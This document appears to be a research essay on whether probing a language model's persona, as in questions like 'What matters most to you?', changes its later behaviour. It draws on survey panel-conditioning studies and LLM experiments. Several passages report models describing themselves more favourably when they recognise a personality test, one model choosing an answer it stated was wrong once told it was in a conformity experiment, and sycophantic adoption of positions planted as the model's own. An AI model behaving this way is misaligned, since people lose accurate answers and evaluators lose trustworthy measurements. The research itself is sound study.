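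The obvious test is to compare how well intentions predict purchases in people who have and haven't answered a survey, but nobody knows the intentions of people who haven't answered. To estimate these, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz, in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), first used the surveyed customers to work out how intentions depend on information that companies had about everybody. From this, they estimated the intentions that customers in both groups would have had before any survey. They then compared how strongly these estimates were related to later purchases in each group.

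Across three large field studies, the correlation was on average 58% higher among surveyed customers. For instance, if it was 0.20 among unsurveyed customers, it would be about 0.32 among surveyed ones. Because the researchers used estimated intentions for both groups, the surveyed customers' own answers did not bias the comparison in their favor. The result still depends on the two groups being alike in ways that the companies' records don't show.

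The evidence here suggests that each customer's own leaning mattered, whereas in the sycophancy results from Kocielnik and colleagues, the models' stated intentions seemed to add nothing.

This makes the small average effects in the meta-analyses less reassuring to anyone studying whether statements predict behavior. Questions could make some people more likely to act and others less likely, and the average effect could still be near zero. The health trials could not easily detect this, because they compared whole groups and had no record of what the unquestioned participants intended.

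### Questions about identity

Some evidence suggests that a question such as "What matters most to you?" is less likely to change behavior because it doesn't mention a plan or a particular act. Spangenberg and colleagues cite Chapman (2001), who found that questions about attitudes changed behavior less than questions about intentions did, and later experiments by van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir with the same result. In the later experiments, only the intention question still had an effect after a longer delay.

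A question could still affect behavior by bringing one of a person's identities to mind. Perkins and colleagues (2008) proposed that asking people whether they will recycle makes them think of themselves as recyclers and then try to live up to that identity. Spangenberg and colleagues report that the question did activate this self-knowledge and raised self-esteem. But the question was about an act, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when researchers ask about the identity itself.

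*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether asking bankers about their work changed how honestly they behaved. The study recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and what their job was. The other half answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which side would win $20 on each toss. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time.

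The employees who had answered questions about their work reported wins on 58.2% of tosses, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered everyday questions. The researchers concluded that thinking of themselves as bankers had made some employees more dishonest. If they are right, a question about identity changed what people did. Anchoring can't explain the change, because the employees had stated only the name of a bank and a job title, and neither answer commits anyone to lying about a coin toss.

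Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) with several hundred bank employees in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. Questions about work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The researchers suggest that norms may differ between banks, so the same question could bring dishonest habits to mind in one workplace and honest ones in another. That is reasonable, but it is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation, that the first result arose by chance in a fairly small sample. Banks that agree to a study of their employees' honesty may also be more honest than other banks.

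The other well-known case is *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (2011), in which Bryan, Walton and colleagues gave registered voters a short survey just before an election. Some versions asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", which refers to a kind of person, and others asked how important it was "to vote", which refers to an act. Among 133 participants in California in 2008, 95.5% of those who read the first wording voted, compared with 81.8% of those who read the second. Among 214 participants in New Jersey the following year, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

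Gerber, Huber and colleagues tested the same wordings on a far larger sample in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* (2016) and found a difference in turnout of approximately zero. Both wordings also raised turnout less than a much shorter message that encouraged people to vote. Bryan and colleagues objected that the new experiment took place during primary elections that few people cared about, when being a voter would have had little appeal. Gerber and colleagues again found no reliable difference in a further experiment during more prominent elections, but the two groups disagreed about that experiment too.

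The objection may be correct, but if the effect appears only when people already care about an election, a researcher can't assume that a question about identity will change what people do in a new setting. Both main groups also answered questions about voting, so even if the original result were solid, it would show only that one wording works better than another, not that asking works better than not asking.

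There is modest evidence that asking people about specific acts changes what they do, and weaker evidence that asking about their identity does. In the two best-known cases, a striking effect in a small sample shrank or vanished when other researchers used a larger one. This suggests that asking an editor "Will you point out every fault in the next paragraph?" is more likely to affect their work than asking "Who are you?"

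### Asking about a feeling

Other research tests whether a question changes a person's state when it is asked, regardless of what they do later. This resembles displacement, and testing it requires a way to measure the state without asking about it. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion* (2013), Kassam and Mendes gave participants a stressful task designed to make them either angry or ashamed, recorded their cardiovascular responses, and asked only some of them to report their emotions.

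Being asked about their feelings changed the cardiovascular responses of participants in the anger condition, but not of those in the shame condition. The researchers attribute this to how much people already attend to themselves when they feel each emotion. Someone who feels ashamed is already thinking about how they look to others, so a question about feelings does little to shift their attention. An angry person is usually thinking about whoever made them angry, and the question turns their attention inward.

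This comparison avoids the answer-format problem in Martorell and Bianchi's activation readouts because Kassam and Mendes recorded the same bodily responses to the same task in people who had reported their emotions and people who had not. But they studied only two emotions, and a change in heart activity doesn't necessarily change what a person later says or does. The result supports the narrower claim that asking about a state can change it, and suggests that whether it does depends on the state.

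## What repeated interviews do to survey respondents

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people several times, in rounds called waves, to find out how they change. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld asked whether repeated interviews might influence people's opinions. If they do, some of the change that a panel records comes from the interviews. Similarly, if a researcher asks a model at turns 5, 10 and 15 what it values, some of the change in its answers might come from the earlier questions.

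Most experiments on the question-behavior effect test one round of questions. Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can show whether the effect grows with repetition. But suppose an unemployed woman tells an interviewer one spring that she has taken no training, and a year later she says she has taken a course. The first interview may have prompted her to enroll, or she may have been embarrassed to say "no" and falsely said "yes" the second time. To tell which happened, researchers need a record of her training that doesn't depend on her answers.

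### When the records change too

Every year, a German panel survey asked people in households on unemployment benefit the same questions about government programs, such as training in how to apply for jobs. In *Participating in a panel survey changes respondents' labour market behaviour* (2019), Bach and Eckman used administrative files to see who had joined these programs. The files covered 38,350 people in households selected for the survey and an equally large random sample of benefit recipients outside it.

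Only 22.8% of the selected people lived in a household that took part. A direct comparison between them and everyone else would be misleading, because people who agree to interviews may also be readier to join programs. The researchers instead compared everyone selected with everyone unselected and attributed the whole difference to the people who took part. In its simplest form, the calculation is

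effect on participants = (average for selected people − average for unselected people) / share who took part

A difference of 1 percentage point between the two groups therefore implies an effect of about 4.4 points on participants (1 / 0.228). This assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who turned it down. The full method also takes account of age, education and work history, and gives these results:

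| Period | Increase in share joining any program | Extra programs per participant | Average programs per unselected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wave 1 | 4.8 points | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| After wave 2 | 6.4 points | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| After wave 3 | 7.5 points | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The same method found no difference between the groups before the survey began, as expected if the selection was random. This is good evidence that the interviews changed what people did, but they did not make people more likely to find a job.

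Bach and Eckman conclude that each further wave strengthened the effect, but the figures in the table may be running totals. The paper describes the three periods as separate, yet the average for unselected people, in the last column, rises by about a third of a program each time, as a running total would. If the figures are running totals, the interviews added 0.07 programs in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.04 in the third, so the effect lasted without getting stronger. However, only about half the people counted as participants after wave 2 had taken part in both waves, which could hide some growth.

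Interviews can also discourage the behavior they ask about. Bach and Eckman cite a study by Crossley and colleagues (2017), in which questions about saving for retirement led members of a Dutch panel to save less on average.

### How one interview affects the next

Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith's cognitive stimulus hypothesis is that being interviewed leads people to reflect on the survey's topics, discuss them with friends and notice them in the news. By the next wave, they may know more, hold firmer opinions or have acted on them. This could explain the German result, since people can learn that job training exists from being asked about it.

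People also learn how the questionnaire works. Someone who reports trouble climbing stairs may get several follow-up questions, and at the next interview she can say she has no trouble so that she finishes sooner. *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) cites a study by Mathiowetz and Lair (1994) that found signs of this in reports of health limitations. A researcher who believed the second answers would think that people had recovered. But experience can also make answers more accurate, as when people learn who counts as a member of their household.

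A bored respondent can save effort by giving minimal answers, even without knowing which answers lead to more questions. Survey researchers call this satisficing. The respondent might say "don't know" without thinking, or tick the same box all the way down a page.

Repeated interviews can make people more or less willing to disclose things about themselves. They may admit to more if they have come to trust the interviewers, or to less if the first interview embarrassed them. Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2014) found that people became more likely to report drunk driving and minor theft after earlier questions about them. Torche and colleagues (2012) found the opposite for drinking, smoking and drug use.

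Interviewers can influence the answers too. Das and colleagues cite research by van der Zouwen and van Tilburg (2001) on how many friends and relatives people name in repeated interviews. Most of the apparent conditioning in that research came from the interviewers' behavior.

### Detecting conditioning with fresh respondents

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people a factual question, and 40% get it right. A year later, 700 of them take the survey again, and 60% get it right. Part of the increase may have come from the public learning something, from the first interview prompting people to look up the answer, or from the worst-informed people dropping out.

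To separate these possibilities, researchers can put the question to a fresh random sample at the time of the second wave. If 45% of the fresh respondents get it right, the public has improved by only 5 points. The other 15 points are bias, which Das and colleagues divide into two parts:

total bias = conditioning + bias from dropout

Researchers can't tell from the fresh sample how large each part is, because nobody knows how the 300 missing people would have answered a second time. Of the 700 who returned, 420 answered correctly. The original sample would have scored 42% if all the missing people had answered wrongly, and 72% if they had all answered correctly. The fresh sample scored 45%, so the effect of the first interview could be anything from −3 to +27 points. If only 100 people had dropped out and 60% of those who returned had still answered correctly, the range would be +9 to +19,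 and the researchers would at least know that the interview had raised scores.

A single estimate requires an assumption, such as that dropout distorts both waves equally. Under that assumption, if the 700 people who returned scored 44% in the first wave and the whole sample scored 40%, dropout accounts for 4 points of the 15-point rise and conditioning for 11.

Panels that never recruit a separate fresh sample have to rely on weaker comparisons. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a description of an Austrian election panel, checks whether people who had completed more of the panel's 23 waves gave worse answers, for example by failing attention checks. But people who stay for 23 waves may have been unusually careful from the start.

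### One earlier interview, two years before

The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, offers a better comparison because it began recruiting overlapping panels in 2006. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) reports convincing evidence that conditioning affects answers to at least some of the survey's questions. Halpern-Manners's dissertation, *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (2013), gives an earlier account of the research with detailed figures.

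He compared two groups in 2008. One had 1,536 people who had first taken part in 2006 and were answering for the second time. The other had 1,581 people who were answering for the first time and took part again in 2010. Everyone in both groups completed at least two interviews, so staying in the survey did not by itself set the experienced group apart. The method still assumes that the people who dropped out of the two panels were similar, and he found no sign that they differed.

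Halpern-Manners tested 297 questions. If conditioning had no effect, about 15 of them should have shown a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, but 35 did. At the stricter 1% level, he found 21 differences where chance would produce about three. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 remained, of which about two are probably false alarms. These are some of the differences:

| Answer in 2008 | Second interview | First interview |
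|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Correctly answered a question about radioactivity | 84.8% | 79.4% |

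The last difference was no longer statistically significant after the correction. The fall in refusals seems to reflect growing trust, which could also explain why some people gave more controversial opinions the second time. The comparison cannot show whether their opinions changed or they became more willing to state them. Most questions showed no clear effect, but a single interview seems to have affected some answers two years later.

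### Asking much more often

If the effects of repeated surveys build up, they should be greater in people who answer more surveys. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Members of a German online panel normally received a survey every two months. The researchers randomly chose 5,598 of them to receive an extra survey every week for 16 weeks, mostly about the pandemic, and kept 799 on the usual schedule.

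Both groups continued to receive the panel's regular surveys. Across 112 comparisons between them, 21 showed a significant difference at first. Differences were more common when the question was closer to the subject of the weekly surveys:

| Type of question | Comparisons | Significant before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions COVID-19 | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Also appeared in the weekly surveys, without mentioning COVID-19 | 29 | 6 (21%) |
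| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 (11%) |

Only five differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons and for people's backgrounds. Four were about COVID-19. People who had answered the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by the disease (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale) and thought they were less likely to catch it. But they were more concerned about it in general, and more of them wanted state governments to have greater powers in a pandemic. They also reported feeling slightly less depressed.

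The experiment is fairly strong evidence that asking more often has little effect on unrelated opinions. It is weaker evidence that interviews have no effect at all, because the 799 people in the comparison group were not new to surveys. Even the newest members had already been invited to ten regular surveys, and the longest-standing members to 46. If most conditioning happens in the first few interviews, both groups had already been conditioned. The correction was also strict and the comparison group fairly small, so the researchers could have missed modest effects.

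*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes a Pew Research Center experiment that compared new respondents with experienced ones and tested the effect of how often people are surveyed on a topic. Pew's panel has more than 13,000 members, who take about two surveys a month. After a November 2019 survey about news habits, Pew randomly chose 1,000 members and asked them nothing more about news for 11 months. It invited 10,855 others to six more surveys on the subject. In August 2020, both groups and a set of new recruits answered some of the same questions.

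Among people who received more questions about news, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who received fewer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the questions had made people more interested in news. The number of surveys made no significant difference to how often people said they discussed politics, but 24% of new recruits said they did so often, compared with 18% of the existing members who had received fewer questions. So the drop in reported attention to public affairs seems to have come gradually with repeated surveys, while the drop in reported political discussion came soon after joining.

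Amaya and colleagues think that people exaggerate at first and become more honest as they come to trust the researchers. This is plausible, since people like to be seen following the news. But the surveys have no independent record of how much anyone reads or talks about politics. Respondents who were tired or had become less interested could produce the same numbers.

Pew also compared panel members recruited in different years. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered to vote, compared with 79% to 82% of earlier recruits. The researchers suggest that joining the panel reminds people to register. Official voting records showed no lasting effect on turnout, but that analysis included only registered voters, so it could not show whether the panel had led anyone to register and then vote.

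### Why knowledge questions are more vulnerable

Das and colleagues tried their method on a Dutch panel and found conditioning in knowledge questions but not in questions about attitudes or behavior. A knowledge question has a correct answer, so everyone who looks it up or hears it from a friend changes their answer in the same direction, which raises the average score. Respondents don't have to remember the interview, as long as the answer comes to mind more easily the next time.

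Reflecting on an opinion doesn't move people in any such fixed direction. After a question about immigration, one person may decide there should be more of it and another that there should be less, which leaves the average unchanged. Other attitudes are too settled for an interview to change. Amaya and colleagues give the example of a survey about religion, which is unlikely to change anyone's idea of God.

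An attitude question can also help someone form an opinion without changing the average answer. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) compared new and experienced respondents on hard questions about attitudes and preferences. New respondents said "don't know" significantly more often, but the two groups' stated preferences did not differ systematically. This resembles self-generated validity, and it could also happen with "What matters most to you?", which has no right answer to look up.

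Conditioning does not always affect answers to knowledge questions. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, report that longer-serving members of AmeriSpeak, an American survey panel, did no better than newer ones on questions such as which party controlled the Senate. This comparison tests the effect of survey experience in general, so it would miss what people learn from seeing a particular question before. Bilgen and Dutwin still advise caution when repeating knowledge questions.

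### First reports in diary studies

Months or years usually pass between the waves of a panel, but several probes can occur within one conversation. The interval seems to matter. In the 2014 study of drunk driving and theft, earlier questions had an effect when the two surveys were a month apart but not when they were a year apart. But the effect on reports of drinking and drug use lasted for a year.

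Diary studies, which ask people about their feelings once or several times a day, are the closest human case to repeated probes. People often report more distress the first time than they do later. The decline could mean that the first report was too high, that people became bored, or that their lives improved. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, investigated the decline in four field experiments by randomly varying when people began, so that on the same date some participants were giving their first report while others had already given one or more.

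People tended to report higher levels the first time they were asked, particularly of negative feelings and physical symptoms. Because the starting dates were random, events in people's lives could not explain the gap. Shrout and colleagues interpret it as a bias in the first report, though the comparison alone does not show which report is more accurate. In a study of persona drift, a similar effect would produce a change between the first and second probes even if the persona had not otherwise changed. If the effect were limited to the first answer, later answers would be stable.

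In *Routinely Randomize Potential Sources of Measurement Reactivity*, Arslan, Reitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether having answered a question before changes how people answer it. They used a diary study of more than 1,300 people that lasted up to 70 days. They left out some questions at random each day, so different people saw a given question for the first time on different days. People gave almost the same answers whether or not a question was new to them.

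This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result. Arslan and colleagues point out that the bias may come from taking the survey for the first time, not from seeing a particular question for the first time. If so, a researcher could not remove the bias by replacing "What matters most to you?" with a newly worded question at each probe, because only the first answer would come from a respondent who was new to being asked.

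## Whether the human explanations fit language models

Some explanations for changes in people cannot apply to a language model within one conversation, and others could apply only in an altered form. Between reports in a diary study, a person sleeps, gets bored and wonders what the researchers want, but nothing happens to a model between messages, and it has only the transcript.

| Explanation | In people | In a model, within one conversation |
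|---|---|---|
| Memory of the earlier answer | Fades | Stays word for word while it is in the transcript |
| Reflection between interviews | Happens privately, over days or months | Absent unless the model writes it out |
| Wish to be consistent | Some evidence | Similar behavior in some models, with a simpler explanation available |
| Fatigue and minimal answers | Can grow with repetition | No tiredness, but short answers may lead to more short answers |
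| Guessing the researcher's purpose | Possible | Possible, and training text describes many famous experiments |

### Memory, reflection and fatigue

Someone interviewed a year ago may remember the topic but not what they said. The text of Marta's answer at turn 5 is the same whether the user comes back after a minute or a month, so time alone can't weaken a probe's effect, though later text might.

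The cognitive stimulus hypothesis depends on people thinking about a survey after the interviewer leaves. A model can reflect only by producing text, and the reflection affects later turns only if that text stays in the input. In AI YOU Town, a model reflects this way when it rewrites persona descriptions every ten turns. The user can also reflect. A job applicant who reads that Marta would rather annoy them than let a bad sentence through may spend the evening rewriting, and the better paragraphs will change the next day's conversation.

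Survey respondents give minimal answers when they get tired. A model doesn't tire, but its answers could still get shorter, because nine one-word answers in a transcript make a tenth more likely. Long conversations can also make models worse at a task. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that performance drops when a task's instructions arrive over several turns. Either change might look like fatigue, but deleting the earlier text would reverse it at once.

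### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Researchers have tested the wish to be consistent more directly. In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, people write an essay against their own view and then often move towards the view they defended. They move more, or only move at all, when they believe they chose to write the essay, since people who were ordered to write it can explain what they did by the order.

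Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this for GPT-4o. Their first study used 150 ChatGPT conversations. They wanted a favorable essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, an unfavorable one in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the remaining 50, as a control. They told the model it was free to choose which side to take on Putin, but that they needed more essays of one kind. They then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Each rating came from a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could affect another.

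The ratings were 2.16 standard deviations higher after a favorable essay than after the control essay, and 1.80 lower after an unfavorable one.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Three groups received the original wording. In the other three, the researchers told the model which essay it must write and added a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average, and d is the size of the difference from the matching control group.

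| Essay | Rating, ordered | d | Rating, told it could choose | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Unfavorable | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

Offering a choice increased the gap between the favorable and control essays from 0.95 to 1.24, and the gap for the unfavorable essay from 0.81 to 1.09. Both increases were statistically significant. About three-quarters of the shift seen with a choice therefore also appeared without one.

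Lehr and colleagues tested whether better essays might have explained the increase by having Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. They found that controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self, but did not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

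They also point out that the effects are far larger than those in human experiments. This comparison probably overstates how much more the model shifts, because the effect size d divides the shift by the variation within each group. Opinions of Putin probably vary much less across 150 runs of one model than across 150 people, so the same shift on the scale produces a larger d.

### Dissonance, or an essay still in the transcript

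When GPT-4o rates Putin, its input already contains about 600 words for or against him. Text that praises a leader usually goes on to rate him well, so a model that continues text should do the same. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, particularly the large shift in the model's ratings after it was ordered to write, since a shift that large is unusual in people under the same conditions.

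*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) reports three replications of the first study. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user pasted one in. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every version, even when the user supplied it. Nobody needs to justify an essay they didn't write, so this is good evidence that the basic shift does not require dissonance.

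The original researchers answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also argued that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice manipulation, so their experiments do not explain the extra quarter of the shift. Lehr and colleagues argue that if the essay's presence in the transcript were the whole explanation, giving the model a choice should make no difference. But the transcript also includes the offer of a choice. People who praise somebody after being told "I insist" may not mean it, so a model that predicts human text well could discount the essay without any drive to be consistent. The two prompts also differed in other ways; for example, only the choice version explained why the researchers wanted one kind of essay.

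The choice condition rules out the simplest alternative, that the essay's tone alone changed the ratings. But it can't distinguish a wish to be consistent from a good prediction of what a willing author would say next. Dissonance also doesn't easily explain why the ratings moved almost as far in one direction as in the other. A writer who already disliked Putin would have nothing to reconcile after criticizing him, so dissonance explains both shifts only if GPT-4o started close to neutral.

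A question such as "What matters most to you?" resembles the choice condition because nobody tells Marta what to answer. Her answer might therefore influence later turns more than a line the user dictated. But her answer is only a sentence, while the experiments used 600-word essays and measured later ratings rather than conduct.

### Whether it matters whose answer it was

Cummins and colleagues argue that all text in the transcript influences the output, whoever wrote it. Some text could still have more influence than other text. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred point on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a note attributing a different position to the model itself, to the user or to another AI.

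GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position over its original one in 91% of cases when the note called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when the note attributed it to the user, and 17% when the note attributed it to another AI. The word "your" accounted for much of this effect. In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of cases when the note began "Note that your" and in 13% when the researchers removed "your".

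This looks like anchoring on a question about values, but GPT-4o had never given the answer that the note attributed to it. It adopted the position because the note labeled that answer as its own. The note could also have served as a hint to give the same answer again.

The effect was much smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the position 12% of the time when the note attributed it to the model itself, only 5 percentage points more than when the note attributed it to another AI. Qwen-3.7-Max had the widest gap among the newer models, at 27 points. Results from GPT-4o, including the Putin result, are therefore a poor guide to how strongly the leading models of late 2026 stick to what they have said.

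### How a transformer reuses earlier text

In a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores the earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those that score highest. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the induction head, a kind of attention head that does in-context copying. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.

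At turn 5, the researcher asked "What matters most to you?" and Marta's reply began with "Clean sentences". When the researcher repeats the question word for word at turn 15, copying makes the new reply more likely to start with "Clean". Copying could therefore keep Marta's answers steady while her editing drifts. This is inferred from how the heads work, since nobody has traced an answer about identity through a model this way. Models also don't always repeat their earlier answers. In *B-score*, answers to a repeated question varied more when the model could see its previous ones.

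Copying also can't explain how an answer to one question affects a different question. Armstrong studied this in 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then asked another about the same subject. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token. He measured its effect as

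κ = L(second answer | first answer "Yes") − L(second answer | first answer "No")

where L is the log-odds of "Yes", the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "No". A positive κ means that an earlier "Yes" makes another "Yes" more likely.

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the inserted answer moved the probability of "Yes" on the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. But in 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, κ was positive for fewer than half of the pairs, meaning that an earlier "Yes" more often made the next "Yes" less likely.

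Some of this may be sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic can't be the whole explanation, because one Qwen model's results changed with the system message even though the questions were the same. κ was positive for 12% of pairs when the message told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% when it made the model a helpful assistant.

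The difference between the activations after an inserted "Yes" and after an inserted "No" had a component that was shared across topics. Removing that component from a band of layers eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. In the smallest models, ten attention heads were enough to carry the whole effect to the next answer. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten carried 28% to 40% of it, so many more heads must have been involved.

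These findings help explain why the evidence on anchoring is so inconsistent. An earlier answer can leave a similar trace in many models and still push later answers in opposite directions, depending on the model, its training and its system message. Extending this to identity is a further inference, because the answers in Armstrong's study were single inserted words about activities, foods, animals and social groups, and the next question followed immediately. An answer like "I'd rather annoy you than let a bad one through" might leave a different trace, and the study does not show whether any trace would affect a paragraph that Marta edits ten turns later.

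### Guessing the researcher's purpose

Salecha and colleagues found that models recognize personality tests and describe themselves more favorably when they do. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the effect of telling a model which experiment it is in. One task copied Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the lengths of some lines before the participant answers. Human participants follow the group in about a third of their answers.

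When the instructions presented the task as routine, three models almost never followed the group. When the system message called it a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of cases, while two Llama models still almost never did. When gpt-oss-120B followed the group, it gave the correct answer in its explanation and then chose the group's answer instead. It also followed the group in 39.2% of cases when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, so it was not just repeating a memorized example.

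The effect is large, but it occurred in only one of three models. Bose also supplied the name of the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a model would work out a researcher's purpose for itself, and the name may have acted as an instruction to conform. Some probes, such as "Are you still Marta?", come close to supplying the name because they reveal what the researcher is checking, unlike a question such as "What would you change in this paragraph?"

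### Question order in people and models

The order of two survey questions can change people's answers to both. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. The pollsters asked half the respondents about Clinton first.

| Politician | Called honest when asked about first | Called honest when asked about second |
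|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%). Kang reports that this second pattern, called the QQ equality, held closely across 72 datasets from human studies.

Kang tried the same test on a small Qwen model, using its token probabilities in place of percentages of respondents. The model was almost certain of its answers in 17 of 18 question pairs when it judged directly, and in 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. With so little variation, the test could not show whether the model changes its answers the way people do. Some results also depended on which label stood for "yes".

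An effect can be hard to see when the model is already nearly certain of its answer. A fall of 2.3 in the log-odds takes a probability from 91% to 50%, but it takes 99.9% only to 99%. In about two-thirds of the pairs in Armstrong's study, the model would have answered the second question with at least 99% confidence if asked it alone. Armstrong could still detect a shift because he measured log-odds, but a researcher who read only the answers would often have seen no change.

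In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues examined whether models share human response biases in surveys. Armstrong cites their work as part of the evidence that models' answers are sensitive to how a survey presents its questions. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), four models answered questions about affordable housing nearby and farther away. Question order shifted one of the study's proximity estimates, labeled θ, by 0.10 to 0.37 in the models, while the human shift of 0.04 was not distinguishable from zero. The overall proximity effect, a separate estimate, shifted by as much as 0.86 in Llama and 0.90 in Qwen. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive to question order.

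The order of answer options and evidence matters too. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options changed average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas such effects in people are generally modest. The researchers suspect this was partly because their underlying model was small. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher guilt ratings in a criminal case when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

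### Which human predictions carry over

The prediction that fits models best is that a question has more influence when the respondent has no settled view. *AMEL* found that earlier judgments mattered most where the models' initial answers were divided. Bose tested whether a number in the prompt pulled gpt-oss-120B's estimates towards it, and found a sharper contrast. The number had no effect on estimates of familiar quantities but almost entirely determined estimates of invented ones, where using the only available number was arguably reasonable. Marta's system message already specifies that she names every fault, so asking her about that should change little. Asking her whether honesty matters more than kindness could change her later answers more.

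In people, questions about a specific intention change behavior more than questions about general attitudes do. We have good reason to expect the same in models, because a question like "Will you point out every fault in the next paragraph?" is about the same thing as the task that follows. Armstrong found that the similarity between two questions' traces predicted how strongly, and in which direction, answering one would affect the answer to the other, but he did not compare specific questions with general ones. The sycophancy results from Kocielnik and colleagues are mixed. Items about independent judgment reduced switching more than a general personality test did, but items about deferring reduced it less than that test. The prediction is plausible but untested for questions about identity.

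Effects that fade over calendar time have no counterpart within a conversation. Neither does the habit of denying a health problem to avoid follow-up questions, since a model has no free time to save. Self-generated validity is harder to rule out, because it requires only that an earlier answer be available for later use, and a transcript preserves answers more reliably than human memory does. However, people tend to treat their earlier answer as a guide to what they think, whereas a model may give later answers that depart from it.

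## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test whether asking Marta about herself changes her editing, researchers can copy her conversation and ask in only some of the copies. Survey researchers can't do this because they can't return a person to the moment before the interview. With copies, researchers can also change one part of the exchange at a time, such as the answer or the subject of the question.

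### Five versions of one conversation

Suppose researchers stop Marta's conversation after turn 14, when her editing has already softened, and make five copies. They leave one alone and insert a short exchange into each of the others. The user then pastes the same weak paragraph into all five, and judges decide whether Marta's reply fits her persona, meaning that it names every fault and doesn't flatter. Repeating this with many starting conversations might give these hypothetical results:

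| Exchange inserted at turn 15 | Replies at turn 16 that fit the persona | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Neutral question, answered "Okay" | 63% | +3 points |
| Identity question, answered "Okay" | 65% | +2 points |
| Identity question, Marta's own answer | 72% | +7 points |
| Identity question, contrary answer written by the researchers | ? | ? |

The neutral question, "What day comes after Tuesday?", has as many words as "What matters most to you?" and gets the same scripted reply. In this example, the interruption adds 3 points, the topic adds 2 and Marta's answer adds 7. Someone who compared only the first and fourth rows would attribute all 12 points to asking about identity, even though the neutral question produced 3 of them. This control is necessary because the placebos in the study by Ding and colleagues had a similar general effect, and asking about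 a reply's length moved Martorell and Bianchi's readouts as much as asking about happiness did.

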